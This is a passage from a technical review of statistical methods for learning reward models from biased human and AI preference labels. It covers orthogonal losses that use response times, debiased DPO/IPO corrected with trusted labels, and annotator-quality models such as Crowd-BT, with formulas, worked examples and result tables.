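Here $\tilde r$ is a preliminary reward estimate, for example from ordinary logistic training on the choices. If $t$ is too high, $T-t$ is negative on average, so subtracting $(T-t)\,\tilde r$ adds roughly the amount by which $r\,t$ is overstated.

To check orthogonality, differentiate the loss for one comparison with respect to the reward, in the direction $h=r-r_0$, where $r_0$ is the true reward difference. This gives

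$$-2\,t\,h\,\big[Y-(T-t)\,\tilde r-r\,t\big].$$

Now change $t$ by a small amount $k$ and $\tilde r$ by a small amount $q$, starting from the truth, where $r=\tilde r=r_0$ and $t=t_0$. To first order, the derivative changes by

$$-2hk\,(Y-r_0T)+2hq\,t_0\,(T-t_0).$$

For every pair, the first term has mean zero because $E[Y\mid X]=r_0\,E[T\mid X]$, and the second has mean zero because $t_0$ is the mean of $T$. The mixed derivative is therefore zero, so the loss is Neyman orthogonal.

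Because the loss is quadratic in $r$, the remaining error also has an exact form. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, it is

$$\hat r-r_0=\frac{(t-t_0)(\tilde r-r_0)}{t}.$$

In the example, if $\tilde r$ is 1.8 and $t$ is still 10% too high, the estimate is 1.98, compared with 1.82 from the naive loss. The error disappears if either nuisance is exactly right, so the estimator is doubly robust.

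An analyst can also skip the separate time model and set $t=\tanh(\tilde r)/\tilde r$, since the diffusion model determines the mean time from the reward. The loss stays orthogonal but depends more heavily on the diffusion model being right.

### How much response times can help

For linear rewards, Sawarni and colleagues derive the large-sample variances of logistic regression, which uses choices alone, and the orthogonal estimator, which also uses response times. They prove that the orthogonal estimator's variance is never larger. The formulas are simplest when every pair has the same reward difference $r$. The variance times the number of labels is then $\cosh^2(r)$ for logistic regression and $r/\tanh(r)$ for the orthogonal estimator. These are 2.4 and 1.3 at $r=1$, and 746 and 4.0 at $r=4$. At $r=4$, logistic regression would need about 186 times as many labels to reach the same variance.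 Both values approach 1 as $r$ approaches 0, so response times add almost nothing for near ties.

This is the basis for calling the improvement exponential, but real data also contain pairs with similar rewards, which are informative even without response times. If reward differences are spread evenly between −4 and 4 and the target is a single coefficient, the same formulas give variances of about 79 without response times and 9.6 with them. The advantage falls from a factor of 186 to about 8, which is still large.

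These results require the nuisance estimation errors to shrink faster than $n^{-\beta_1}$ for $t$ and $n^{-\beta_2}$ for $\tilde r$, where $\beta_1\ge 1/4$ and $\beta_2\ge 1/2-\beta_1$. If $\beta_1=0.4$, then $\beta_2=0.1$ is enough. Allowing a slower rate for $\tilde r$ is useful because it is estimated from the choices, and its error can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards. The separate condition on $t$ looks stricter than necessary, since only the product of the two errors enters the exact formula above.

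*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already combined choices with response times. It assumes that the reward is linear and that an algorithm selects which pairs to show. The newer guarantees apply to comparisons drawn from an unknown distribution, as most preference data are, and extend to non-linear rewards.

### Data splitting and data reuse

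For general reward functions, including neural networks, Sawarni and colleagues bound the error at a finite sample size. If $S$ is the largest possible reward difference, the squared error is at most

$$4S^2\,(\text{excess loss of the second stage})+4S^4\,(\text{nuisance error})^4$$

in the most favourable case. This is Foster and Syrgkanis's bound with explicit constants, which can offset much of the benefit of orthogonality. With $S=4$, the constant on the nuisance term is 1,024, so a nuisance error of 0.1 could add 0.1 to the squared error. The bounds are loose in $S$, as the paper acknowledges.

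The first term depends on whether the analyst splits or reuses the data. Data splitting fits the nuisances on one half and the reward on the other, while data reuse fits both on the full dataset. In either case, the bound depends on the critical radius, a measure of how easily a class of functions can fit noise. Under splitting, the class contains only reward functions, because the nuisances are fixed before the second half of the data is used. Under reuse, both fits use the same labels, so the class must contain every combination of reward function and nuisance. This larger class has a larger critical radius, which gives a slower guaranteed rate.

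Splitting the data leaves each stage with only half the labels. In theory, splitting should do better than reusing the data when the time model is much more complex than the reward model, while reuse may do better when both are simple. Cross-fitting avoids giving up half the labels, and the variance results for linear rewards also apply to it.

Both bounds also require the analyst to cap very long response times, because a single extreme value could otherwise dominate the squared loss. Capping introduces a small bias that shrinks as the cap increases.

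### Three simulated experiments

The first experiment uses linear rewards with 5 or 10 features. Sawarni and colleagues draw pairs from a sphere, simulate choices and response times from the diffusion model, and increase the size of the true coefficients, averaging over ten datasets at each size. The error of logistic regression grows rapidly with the coefficients, and the orthogonal loss does better than both logistic regression and the naive loss. Logistic regression trains on the whole dataset, while the other two set part of it aside to estimate the nuisances, so the comparison doesn't favour the orthogonal loss.

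In the second experiment, the true reward is a random neural network with ten inputs and hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The learned network is smaller, with hidden layers of 32 and 16. Each training size uses three true networks, four training runs on each and 3,000 test pairs. The orthogonal loss again does best. The paper plots data splitting and data reuse separately but doesn't discuss which is better.

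A variant with 2,000 training pairs tests the case where the barrier is unknown. It uses a second orthogonal loss, which replaces $\tilde r$ with an estimate of $E[Y\mid X]$ and recovers the reward up to scale. The paper reports the mean squared error between the learned and true rewards, and the regret, which is the reward lost by choosing the answer with the highest learned reward.

| Barrier | Error: choices only | Error: naive loss | Error: orthogonal loss | Regret: choices only | Regret: naive loss | Regret: orthogonal loss |
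|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.10 | 10.30 | 9.26 | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| 1.5 | 18.41 | 12.30 | 9.75 | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.312 |
| 2.5 | 20.19 | 13.15 | 10.14 | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

Across all eleven barriers tested, the orthogonal loss cuts the error by 29–50% relative to choices alone and by 10–24% relative to the naive loss. Its regret is 14–20% lower than with choices alone. Compared with the naive loss, its regret is at most 6% lower, and it is very slightly higher at two barriers. So nearly all of the improvement in decisions comes from using response times at all. Orthogonality mainly makes the estimated size of the reward differences more accurate, and this often doesn't change which answer has the higher estimated reward.

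The third experiment is closer to practice and uses Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 examples of images generated from text prompts. Sawarni and colleagues represent each prompt and image by 1,024-dimensional embeddings from CLIP, a model that maps text and images into a common space. They train a four-layer network on these embeddings, test it on 10,000 further pairs, and repeat each run with three random seeds. The orthogonal loss gives clearly lower error and regret than either alternative.

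The experiment uses real prompts and images but simulated choices and response times. An existing scoring model, PickScore, supplies the "true" reward, and the diffusion model generates every choice and time from it. The experiment therefore shows that the loss works with realistic inputs when its assumptions hold exactly. It provides no evidence that human response times satisfy those assumptions.

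### When annotators differ

Sawarni and colleagues assume that everyone shares one reward function and that the features capture any differences between people. These assumptions could fail in several ways with real annotators.

Annotators may have different barriers. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the specialists who label coding prompts have a barrier of 2 and the hurried crowd that labels poetry has a barrier of 0.5. Logistic training estimates $2ar$, so a true difference of 1 becomes 4 in coding and 1 in poetry. The ratio of mean choice to mean time estimates $r/a$, so the same difference becomes 0.5 in coding and 2 in poetry. Switching to response times without modelling the barrier would therefore reverse the distortion, not remove it. Combining the two estimates could in principle separate caution from reward, because $a$ cancels from their product.

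The loss also doesn't remove position effects. Suppose an annotator's evidence starts at 0.2 instead of zero, closer to the barrier for the first-shown answer. With $a=1$, this annotator picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and the ratio puts that answer ahead by 0.21. Orthogonality doesn't protect against this error because the loss has no term for position.

Annotators may also have different preferences. Suppose 70% of them prefer answer A by 0.5 and 30% prefer answer B by 3. On average B is ahead by 0.55, but about 51% of choices go to A. Mean times are always positive, so the ratio has the same sign as the majority choice, and here it puts A ahead by 0.03.

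*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) solves this last problem under the different assumption that annotators may have any mixture of rewards but all share one unknown barrier. The method estimates the barrier from the response times and then weights each choice by a function of its own time. For a very fast choice, the weight is roughly the barrier divided by the time, which is the speed at which the evidence must have accumulated. The weighted choices average to the population's mean reward difference, even if each anonymous annotator supplies only one label.

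This weighting could be risky with careless annotators. Someone who clicks immediately looks like someone with a very strong preference, and if they always click on the first answer, the errors won't average out. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators and over time.

### Reading time

Recorded response times also include time spent taking in the options, which the diffusion model treats as separate from deciding. Researchers often assume that this non-decision time is constant for simple visual choices, but Sawarni and colleagues note that it may depend on the text when the options are in language. The analyst has to subtract the non-decision time before using the loss.

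They argue that errors in this subtraction hardly matter. Their corollary says that if the estimated non-decision time is off by $\varepsilon$, the squared error in the reward grows only like $\varepsilon^4$ in the most favourable case. The argument appears to be mistaken. Orthogonality protects against an error in $t$ when the times $T$ are correct, but here the same error enters both. It cancels from $T-t$, so the correction can't detect it, and the loss converges to

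$$\frac{E[Y\mid X]}{t_0(X)+\varepsilon}.$$

This is a first-order error, as with the naive loss. If 0.1 units of reading time remain in the data, a true difference of 0.5 is estimated as 0.45, 2 as 1.66, and 4 as 2.86. The distortion is greatest for strong preferences, where response times were supposed to help most.

Reading can take up most of the recorded time when answers are long. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult query. If they spent 400 of those seconds reading, a 5% error in the estimated reading time would be 20 seconds, more than the 19 seconds spent deciding. People may also form a preference while they read, in which case reading and deciding are not separate stages.

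### Response times from real annotators

Echenique and colleagues test their method on recorded human response times, but the choices are much simpler than comparisons between answers. In 13,793 trials, 98 participants chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The task was to recover the average weights people put on money and delay. With 5,000 choices, the estimated weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, compared with 0.993–0.994 for choices alone, where 1 means the directions match exactly. The estimates from choices alone were already so close that response times had little room to improve them. Echenique and colleagues also point out that standard preference datasets for language models don't include response times.

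MultiPref does provide such times for text, from 227 crowdworkers who judged answers to 5,323 prompts. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used them in a method that makes weaker assumptions than the orthogonal loss. The method compares times only within groups, such as one annotator's labels, and assumes only that faster choices within a group tend to reflect stronger preferences. In simulations, including some with the diffusion model, it needed 61–83% of the data to match ordinary Bradley-Terry training. A method that used times but ignored differences in annotators' speed did worse than one that used no times.

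ResponseRank performed poorly on MultiPref's real response times, and Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that response time is not a useful signal of preference strength in that dataset. They suggest that the labelling task may be responsible, because annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge separate categories and give reasons, which lengthened the recorded times. ResponseRank worked when they replaced speed with agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair, improving accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3 percentage points. The orthogonal loss would probably have performed even worse with the same times, because it requires their averages with reading time removed, not only their order.

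## The case for correcting biased labels with a small trusted sample

Orthogonal losses require an equation for how annotators choose. The equation needs a term for position and a diffusion model for response times, and any annotator habit that nobody thought of still affects the estimated reward. If some labels can be trusted, the analyst can avoid listing the habits by comparing cheap labels with trusted ones on the same pairs, measuring the error in the cheap labels, and subtracting it.

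Correcting biased labels with a small trusted sample suits developers who rely on AI judges. Liu and colleagues describe AI feedback as replacing the human choice probability with an AI proxy, so any bias in the judge distorts the training objective. Human labels are scarcer but usually more trustworthy. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of label.

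### The residual correction

Let $Z$ be the trusted label for a pair and $\hat Z$ the judge's label, each equal to 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second. Suppose the judge labels $N$ pairs, and trusted annotators label $n$ others. The corrected estimate of how often people prefer the first answer is

$$\frac1N\sum_{\text{cheap}}\hat Z_i+\frac1n\sum_{\text{trusted}}(Z_i-\hat Z_i).$$

The judge must also label the trusted pairs, which costs little. If the trusted pairs are a random sample from the same pool, the two judge terms cancel on average, however biased the judge is. Statisticians now call this method prediction-powered inference, after work published in 2023, but Xia and colleagues trace it to survey sampling in the 1970s.

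In the earlier example, a short answer is better by 0.5, but a biased annotator favours the long one. Trusted annotators with no preference for length choose the short answer 62.2% of the time, and the judge chooses it 42.6% of the time. The judge labels 10,000 such pairs. Trusted annotators label another 500 and choose the short answer in 311 of them, while the judge chooses it in 213 of the same 500. They disagree on 162 pairs and agree on the other 338, or about 68%.

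| Labels used | Short answer chosen | Reward difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from the judge | 42.6% | −0.30 | 0.020 |
| All 10,500, pooled | 43.5% | −0.26 | 0.020 |
| 500 trusted | 62.2% | 0.50 | 0.092 |
| Judge's labels, corrected | 62.2% | 0.50 | 0.104 |

Pooling the two sets of labels barely helps, because the judge's labels far outnumber the trusted ones. The correction removes the bias, but in this case the result is slightly less precise than using the 500 trusted labels alone. Each disagreement between the judge and the trusted labels adds noise to the estimate of the judge's error, and adding more judge labels would not reduce that noise.

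The judge's cheap labels become worthwhile when it agrees with people on about 74% of pairs. If it agreed on 80% and erred only by choosing the long answer, the standard error would fall to 0.078, about what 690 trusted labels would give. A later version of the method, PPI++, scales the judge's contribution by a coefficient. With the original 68% agreement, the best coefficient is about 0.38 and gives a standard error of 0.085.

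Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, reach a similar result for comparing language models. They use a large log in which users chose the model themselves and a small experiment that assigned models at random. They prove that the experiment, together with replayed model outputs, is enough to determine each model's value. The log can help only by reducing estimation error. They tested six estimators, including some that correct residuals, and none was best in every setting.

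### Debiased DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on comparisons, with $\beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ as the reward. $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its frozen starting point, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss is still Bradley-Terry, so biased labels cause the same errors as in an explicit reward model.

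Let $f$ be the difference between the two answers' rewards and $\ell(f,Z)=\log(1+e^f)-Zf$ the usual logistic loss. The debiased DPO of Xia and colleagues minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{\text{cheap}}\ell(f_i,\hat Z_i)-\frac1n\sum_{\text{trusted}}w_i\big[\ell(f_i,\hat Z_i)-\ell(f_i,Z_i)\big].$$

The bracket simplifies to $(Z_i-\hat Z_i)f_i$, so pairs on which the judge and the trusted annotator agree contribute nothing to the correction, and each disagreement pushes the reward towards the trusted choice. This push stays constant as the reward difference grows, so a network flexible enough to score those pairs separately could lower the loss without limit by making their reward differences larger. The theory rules this out by assuming bounded rewards. In practice, training needs early stopping or some other limit.

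The weight $w_i$ is there because trusted comparisons often come from an existing dataset, with answers from different models. A judge's error on those answers may differ from its error on the new ones. The weight is a density ratio:

$$w(y_1,y_2\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_1\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_2\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ generated the answers in the cheap data and $\pi_{\text{Hum}}$ those in the trusted data. It gives more weight to trusted pairs that resemble the cheap ones. In their experiments, Xia and colleagues estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. They use sample splitting for the same reason as in cross-fitting, so the classifier that weights a pair has not trained on that pair.

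They prove that the reward lost relative to the best policy is of order

$$\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\left[\left(\frac vN\right)^{1/4}+\left(\frac{v\nu}{n}\right)^{1/4}+\sqrt{\nu}\,\|\hat w-w\|\right].$$

Here $v$ measures the complexity of the model class and $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge disagrees with people. A better judge reduces both the number of trusted labels needed and the error caused by wrong weights. Halving a fourth-root term takes 16 times as many labels. Under further conditions the fourth roots become square roots, and Xia and colleagues verify those conditions for frozen networks with a trainable linear reward head.

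The bound has little numerical use because it requires every possible answer to have a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ under the reference model, and $\varepsilon$ is extremely small for a paragraph of text.

### Debiased IPO and its efficiency claim

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) trains a model to maximise the probability that people prefer its answers to the reference model's, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. It doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. Debiased IPO samples fresh answers from both models, averages the judge's preference for the trained model's answers, and subtracts the judge's weighted error on the trusted pairs. The weights compare the trained model with the source of the trusted answers, so they change throughout training.

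Xia and colleagues prove that this estimate of the preference probability can reach the semiparametric efficiency bound, the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples. The result applies to evaluating a fixed policy, not to searching for a better one, and it requires the judge's exact probabilities rather than yes-or-no labels.

The method's guarantee of lowest variance also requires the judge's error to vanish as the data grow. A judge with a persistent bias toward long answers fails this condition. With correct weights, the method would still remove the bias, but it would lose the guarantee, even though biases like this motivated the method.

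### Results on sentiment, summaries and dialogue

The experiments use deliberately biased judges. In the sentiment task, the model must complete a film review positively, and the judge favours the first-listed completion when two are close. The judge favours longer summaries of Reddit posts, and in dialogue it favours answers that are probable under its own language model. These judges agree with the trusted labels 63–67% of the time. By default, trusted labels make up 20% of the data.

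The trusted labels in these tests came from models rather than people. A sentiment model labelled the reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the summaries and dialogue. Haiku also evaluated the results, as did GPT-6 Luna, which was not used in training. The table gives win rates in per cent against the initial fine-tuned model for sentiment, and against the dataset's reference answers for summaries and dialogue.

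| Task and evaluator | DPO, mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO, all clean | IPO, mixed labels | Debiased IPO | IPO, all clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 83.1 | 86.8 | 89.9 | 70.2 | 73.5 | 89.5 |
| Summaries, Haiku | 71.8 | 74.6 | 81.6 | 65.6 | 69.8 | 78.3 |
| Summaries, GPT | 71.9 | 74.1 | 77.2 | 67.7 | 67.0 | 77.2 |
| Dialogue, Haiku | 57.0 | 59.7 | 64.5 | 58.8 | 60.6 | 63.6 |
| Dialogue, GPT | 53.8 | 55.4 | 58.9 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 59.1 |

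Debiased DPO closes 29–55% of the gap between mixed and clean labels. The gains in dialogue are uncertain because each win rate has a margin of error of 1.9 points, which doesn't include variation between training runs. Debiased IPO is less consistent. When the share of trusted summary labels rose from 5% to 30%, its win rate as judged by GPT fell from 68.2% to 63.5%, while debiased DPO improved under both evaluators.

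A variant called DIPO+ adds a term that uses only the trusted labels, and raises the sentiment win rate from 73.5% to 86.8%. But Xia and colleagues point out that, at its default setting, the extra term also halves the effective penalty for moving away from the reference model. Some of the improvement may come from this weaker penalty.

The main tables don't include DPO trained on the trusted labels alone. That comparison matters most because, in the worked example, using a judge with 63–67% agreement makes the estimate less precise than using only the trusted labels. The results therefore show that correcting the cheap labels works better than mixing them in carelessly, but not that they were worth using.

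### Doubly robust preference optimisation

A similar correction works without a separate set of cheap labels. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, start from human comparisons of answers that both came from a reference policy. They want to know how often people would prefer a new policy $\pi$ to that reference. For one comparison, their estimate is

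$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y_a)\big]+\frac12\left[\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right]\big[Z-\hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big].$$

The preference model $\hat g$ predicts the probability that people prefer one answer to another. The first term uses it to predict how well $\pi$ would perform, and the second corrects that prediction using people's actual choices. An outside judge can serve as $\hat g$, in which case the human comparisons are the trusted sample.

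Training chooses the policy with the highest estimate, minus the usual penalty. The preference probability lost relative to the best available policy is at most of order

$$\beta+\sqrt{\frac vn}+\left\|\frac{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\right\|\cdot\|\hat g-g\|.$$

As with the earlier doubly robust estimators, the two nuisance errors enter the bound only as a product. The corresponding bound for ordinary RLHF contains the full error in the reward, and the one for DPO contains the full error in the reference policy. These are upper bounds, so they make it plausible that the doubly robust policy is better but don't prove it.

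A simulation with film reviews confirms the double robustness. Xu and colleagues replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with a model that had never been fine-tuned, or both. The error barely fell beyond 800 comparisons when both were wrong, but it became much smaller when either was right.

On real dialogue data, with GPT-4o as the evaluator, the results depended on the choice of $\hat g$. With a Bradley-Terry model, the method won 57% of comparisons against ordinary RLHF and roughly tied with DPO. The method did better with a more general preference model. In theory, $\hat g$ should hardly matter if the reference policy is accurate. Probably either the reference policy was not accurate enough or the samples were too small for the theory to apply.

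### Two relatives of debiased DPO

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to reduce variance rather than bias. The method fits a rich auxiliary model of people's choices, then trains a simpler reward model to minimize the loss on the human labels, minus the loss the auxiliary model predicts for the same pairs, plus the loss it predicts for fresh pairs. If the reference policy is known, the two predicted losses cancel on average. When all weights equal 1, debiased DPO has the same form but uses a judge in place of the auxiliary model.

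An auxiliary model fitted to the same human labels adds no new evidence about preferences. It can still help when the simple reward model is wrong, because that model's best fit then depends on which answers are in the sample, and the auxiliary model's predictions on new pairs average out this dependence. Ye and colleagues prove that it brings no gain in large samples when the reward model is correct. On dialogue data, their method's answers beat DPO's in about 80% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini. Gains on summaries were modest.

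Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) apply the residual correction to image generators in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*. They draw the human-labelled pairs at random from the pool, so every pair has the same known chance of a human label and they need no density ratio. They prove that the method then converges to the right answer even if the judge has a permanent bias.

They also show that the corrected loss is equivalent to ordinary training with altered labels. For a pair with a human label, the new label is

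$$\hat Z+\frac{N+n}{n}(Z-\hat Z).$$

With 10,000 cheap labels and 500 trusted ones, the multiplier is 21. If the judge's label is 0 and the person's is 1, the training label becomes 21. These extreme labels balance out across pairs, so the loss is unbiased, but a few disagreements can have a large effect on it. Pham and colleagues use training batches with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, which reduces the multiplier to 2.

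The image experiments used 1,250 human labels and 3,750 from a vision-language model, and they include the comparison missing from the language experiments. Images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a PickScore of 21.76 with human labels alone, 21.71 with naive mixing, 21.91 with the corrected loss, and 21.88 with 5,000 human labels. The vision-language model agreed with people on 83% of these pairs. Human raters preferred the corrected model's images to the naive model's in 54% of comparisons, excluding ties.

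When the cheap labels were randomly flipped until only half were right, the corrected loss scored 21.65, which was better than naive mixing (21.56) but worse than the human labels alone, as the worked example would predict. Noise doesn't fully explain the results, however. When CLIP was the judge, its labels also matched people's only half the time, yet the corrected loss did nearly as well as with the better judge.

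The correction also needs a judge that was not trained on the trusted labels. A judge trained on them will reproduce them, so the differences $Z-\hat Z$ will shrink towards zero, removing both the correction and the evidence of bias. Pham and colleagues saw little benefit from the correction when the image generator labelled its own training pairs.

### What these methods treat as nuisance

| Method | Model of people's choices | Adjustment for how the data arose |
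|---|---|---|
| Debiased DPO | AI judge | Density ratio between two sources of answers |
| Debiased IPO | AI judge | Policy that wrote the trusted answers |
| Doubly robust optimisation | Fitted or external preference model | Reference policy |
| Variance-reduced optimisation | Auxiliary model fitted to human labels | Reference policy, assumed known |
| Debiased DPO for diffusion | Vision-language model | Chance of receiving a human label, known |

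The two right-hand columns list the nuisance parameters, which don't include an annotator's sensitivity, position effect or preference for length. All five methods try to estimate the choices of the people who supplied the trusted labels, so those people's habits are part of the target. "Doubly robust" here means robust to a bad preference model or a bad reference policy, not to a careless annotator.

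### When the trusted labels have habits too

If the trusted annotators in the worked example have a quarter of the judge's bias toward length, the corrected reward difference converges to 0.3 instead of 0.5. Comparing their labels with the judge's cannot detect this error, because the comparison measures only how the two differ. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that human raters have biases of their own, such as favouring photorealism over following the prompt, and aim only to close the gap between model and human.

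Small trusted samples also tend to come from few people. With ten annotators, their average taste shifts the estimate by about 0.25, as noted earlier. The standard error of 0.104 doesn't include this shift because it treats the labels as independent. Xia and colleagues make the same assumption and list relaxing it as future work. Spreading the 500 labels over 250 people would reduce the typical shift to 0.05. Deciding who should count as trusted is harder, since reasonable people disagree about what makes an answer good.

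A small sample also can't reliably correct a judge's bias that varies by topic. With 20 topics and 25 trusted labels in each, the standard error of each topic's correction is about 11 percentage points. A correction with that much error can reveal a large bias in one topic, but it is too imprecise to adjust every topic.

### When the two sources contain different answers

Density-ratio weights can greatly reduce the effective size of the trusted sample. Suppose 10% of the answers in the trusted data are long, compared with 40% in the cheap data, and length is the only difference between them. A trusted pair with two long answers gets a weight of $4\times4=16$. Such pairs make up 1% of the sample, or five of the 500, but receive 16% of the total weight. If the judge's errors have the same variance for all pairs, the 500 weighted labels give only about as much precision as 125 unweighted ones.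 If the trusted data contain no long answers, overlap fails and reweighting cannot correct for the difference.

Using exact text probabilities makes this much worse because they multiply across tokens. If one model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability 5% higher than the other model does, the ratio of their probabilities for the whole answer is about 17,000. Developers therefore clip the weights. In debiased IPO, Xia and colleagues restrict them to between 0.8 and 1.25, although their theorems assume unclipped weights.

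In the example, a pair with one long and one short answer should get a weight of 2.67. Clipping it to 1.25 would remove only 47% of the judge's bias on such pairs. But when Xia and colleagues widened the clipping range to 0.7–1.43, win rates fell, so the extra noise seems to have outweighed the reduction in bias. For debiased DPO, using estimated weights instead of setting them all to 1 raised the summary win rate by only 0.6 points under Haiku, which is within the margin of error.

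If the analyst draws the trusted pairs at random from the pool that the judge labels, as Pham and colleagues do, the weights aren't needed. But the analyst then has to pay for new human labels and can't reuse an old preference dataset.

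## The case for modelling annotators explicitly

A third approach is to write an equation for how each annotator chooses and estimate its parameters together with the reward. If the equation is right, this approach uses the labels as efficiently as possible, and a developer can also see which annotators are worth paying.

Psychologists have modelled individual respondents explicitly since at least 1960, when Georg Rasch expressed a pupil's log-odds of answering a test question correctly as the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, lists Rasch's model among the origins of models with separate parameters for each annotator.

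### Crowd-BT and its successors

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, applied the idea to comparisons in a model called Crowd-BT. Annotator $k$ has a quality $q_k$, the probability of reporting the true preference and not its opposite. If $\Delta$ is the difference in score between two items, the annotator picks the first with probability

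$$q_k\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-q_k)\,\sigma(-\Delta).$$

A quality of 1 gives Bradley-Terry, 0.5 gives a coin toss, and 0 describes someone who systematically reverses the better and the worse item.

Low quality and low sensitivity affect accuracy differently as $\Delta$ grows. When $\Delta=4$, an annotator with quality 0.9 and one with sensitivity 0.5 both pick the better item about 88% of the time. When $\Delta=8$, the first picks it 90% of the time and the second 98%. Crowd-BT therefore suits annotators who occasionally misread the question, however obvious the answer, while a sensitivity parameter suits those who miss small differences but notice large ones. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) models sensitivity by giving each user a separate noise level.

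Which description fits better seems to depend on the task. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared both with plain Bradley-Terry on two crowdsourced datasets. On 250,249 judgments of which of two faces was older, the sensitivity model ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, Crowd-BT 79.17% and Bradley-Terry 79.01%. On 11,763 judgments of which of two passages was harder to read, Crowd-BT scored 70.0%, the sensitivity model 69.6% and Bradley-Terry 68.0%.

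These gains are small for several hundred or several thousand extra parameters. One reason may be that the organisers of the face dataset had already removed workers who failed on obvious pairs. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, who made up as much as 44% of the workforce, Bradley-Terry's accuracy fell substantially and that of the annotator models fell much less.

All of these methods rank a fixed list of items. A reward model has to score text that nobody has compared before.

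### Sensitivity as a function of traits

In their analysis of PRISM, Liu and colleagues make sensitivity a function of personal traits, so that people with few labels can borrow strength from others like them. With $W$ for the annotator's traits and $D$ for the difference between the two answers' features, the log-odds are

$$\gamma(W)\,\theta^\top D, \qquad \gamma(W) = \psi_0(W) + \delta^\top\psi(W).$$

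The reward weights $\theta$ and the trait coefficients $\delta$ are unknown. The term $\psi_0$ has no unknown coefficient and fixes the scale, which is necessary because choices depend only on the product of sensitivity and reward.

Shejole and colleagues fix the scale by rescaling the rewards to a standard spread after each round of fitting. Liu and colleagues set $\psi_0$ to the first component of the trait list, which gives that component a coefficient of 1. The 0.28 they report for participants aged 55 to 64 is therefore a relative amount, 28% of that coefficient.

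If the first component is a constant, the convention assumes only that the baseline group chooses better than chance. If it indicates membership in a particular group, the convention also assumes that membership raises sensitivity. Changing a negative coefficient to 1 would reverse the sign of every reward.

### Fitting both sets of parameters

The product also makes the model harder to fit, because the loss isn't convex. Suppose annotators choose the better of two answers 73% of the time. A sensitivity of 1 with a reward difference of 1 fits this perfectly, and so does a sensitivity of −1 with a difference of −1. At the midpoint, both numbers are 0 and the model predicts 50%, which fits worse. A convex loss is never higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Fixing the scale removes the tie between the two solutions, but Liu and colleagues show that the loss still need not be jointly convex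 in $\theta$ and $\delta$.

It is convex in either one when the other is held fixed. If the sensitivities are known, estimating $\theta$ is a logistic regression on $\gamma(W)D$. If the rewards are known, estimating $\delta$ is a logistic regression on the traits multiplied by the reward difference. Alternating gradient descent takes a small step on each in turn:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta_1\,\overline{(Y-p)\,\gamma(W)\,D}, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta + \eta_2\,\overline{(Y-p)\,(\theta^\top D)\,\psi(W)}.$$

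Bars denote averages over the data, $p$ is the current predicted probability, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are step sizes, and the update for $\delta$ uses the new $\theta$. A surprising choice changes the reward a lot when the annotator is sensitive, and changes the sensitivity a lot when the two answers have very different rewards.

Liu and colleagues prove that the squared error shrinks geometrically with the number of steps until only sampling error of order $1/n$ remains. But the proof requires a starting point already close to the truth, and it is hard to know whether a given starting point is close enough.

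### Weak coupling and orthogonality

The proof also requires the two blocks of parameters to interact only weakly. The interaction is the matrix

$$C = E\big[p(1-p)\,\gamma(W)\,(\theta^\top D)\,D\,\psi(W)^\top\big],$$

and its norm has to be below a bound that depends on how much the traits and the answers vary. This is closely related to Neyman orthogonality. Up to sign, $C$ is the derivative of the expected reward score with respect to $\delta$. If $C$ were zero, the ordinary score would already be orthogonal.

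With the yes-or-no traits used for PRISM, $C$ can't be zero if sensitivities are positive. Multiplying $C$ by $\theta^\top$ gives, for each trait, an average of $p(1-p)\,\gamma(W)\,(\theta^\top D)^2$ over the people who have the trait, which is positive. This happens because making older participants more sensitive has the same effect on their choices as scaling up all the rewards.

An orthogonal score subtracts this interaction, whatever its size. A full joint fit does the same implicitly, and once it has converged the precision for $\theta$ depends on

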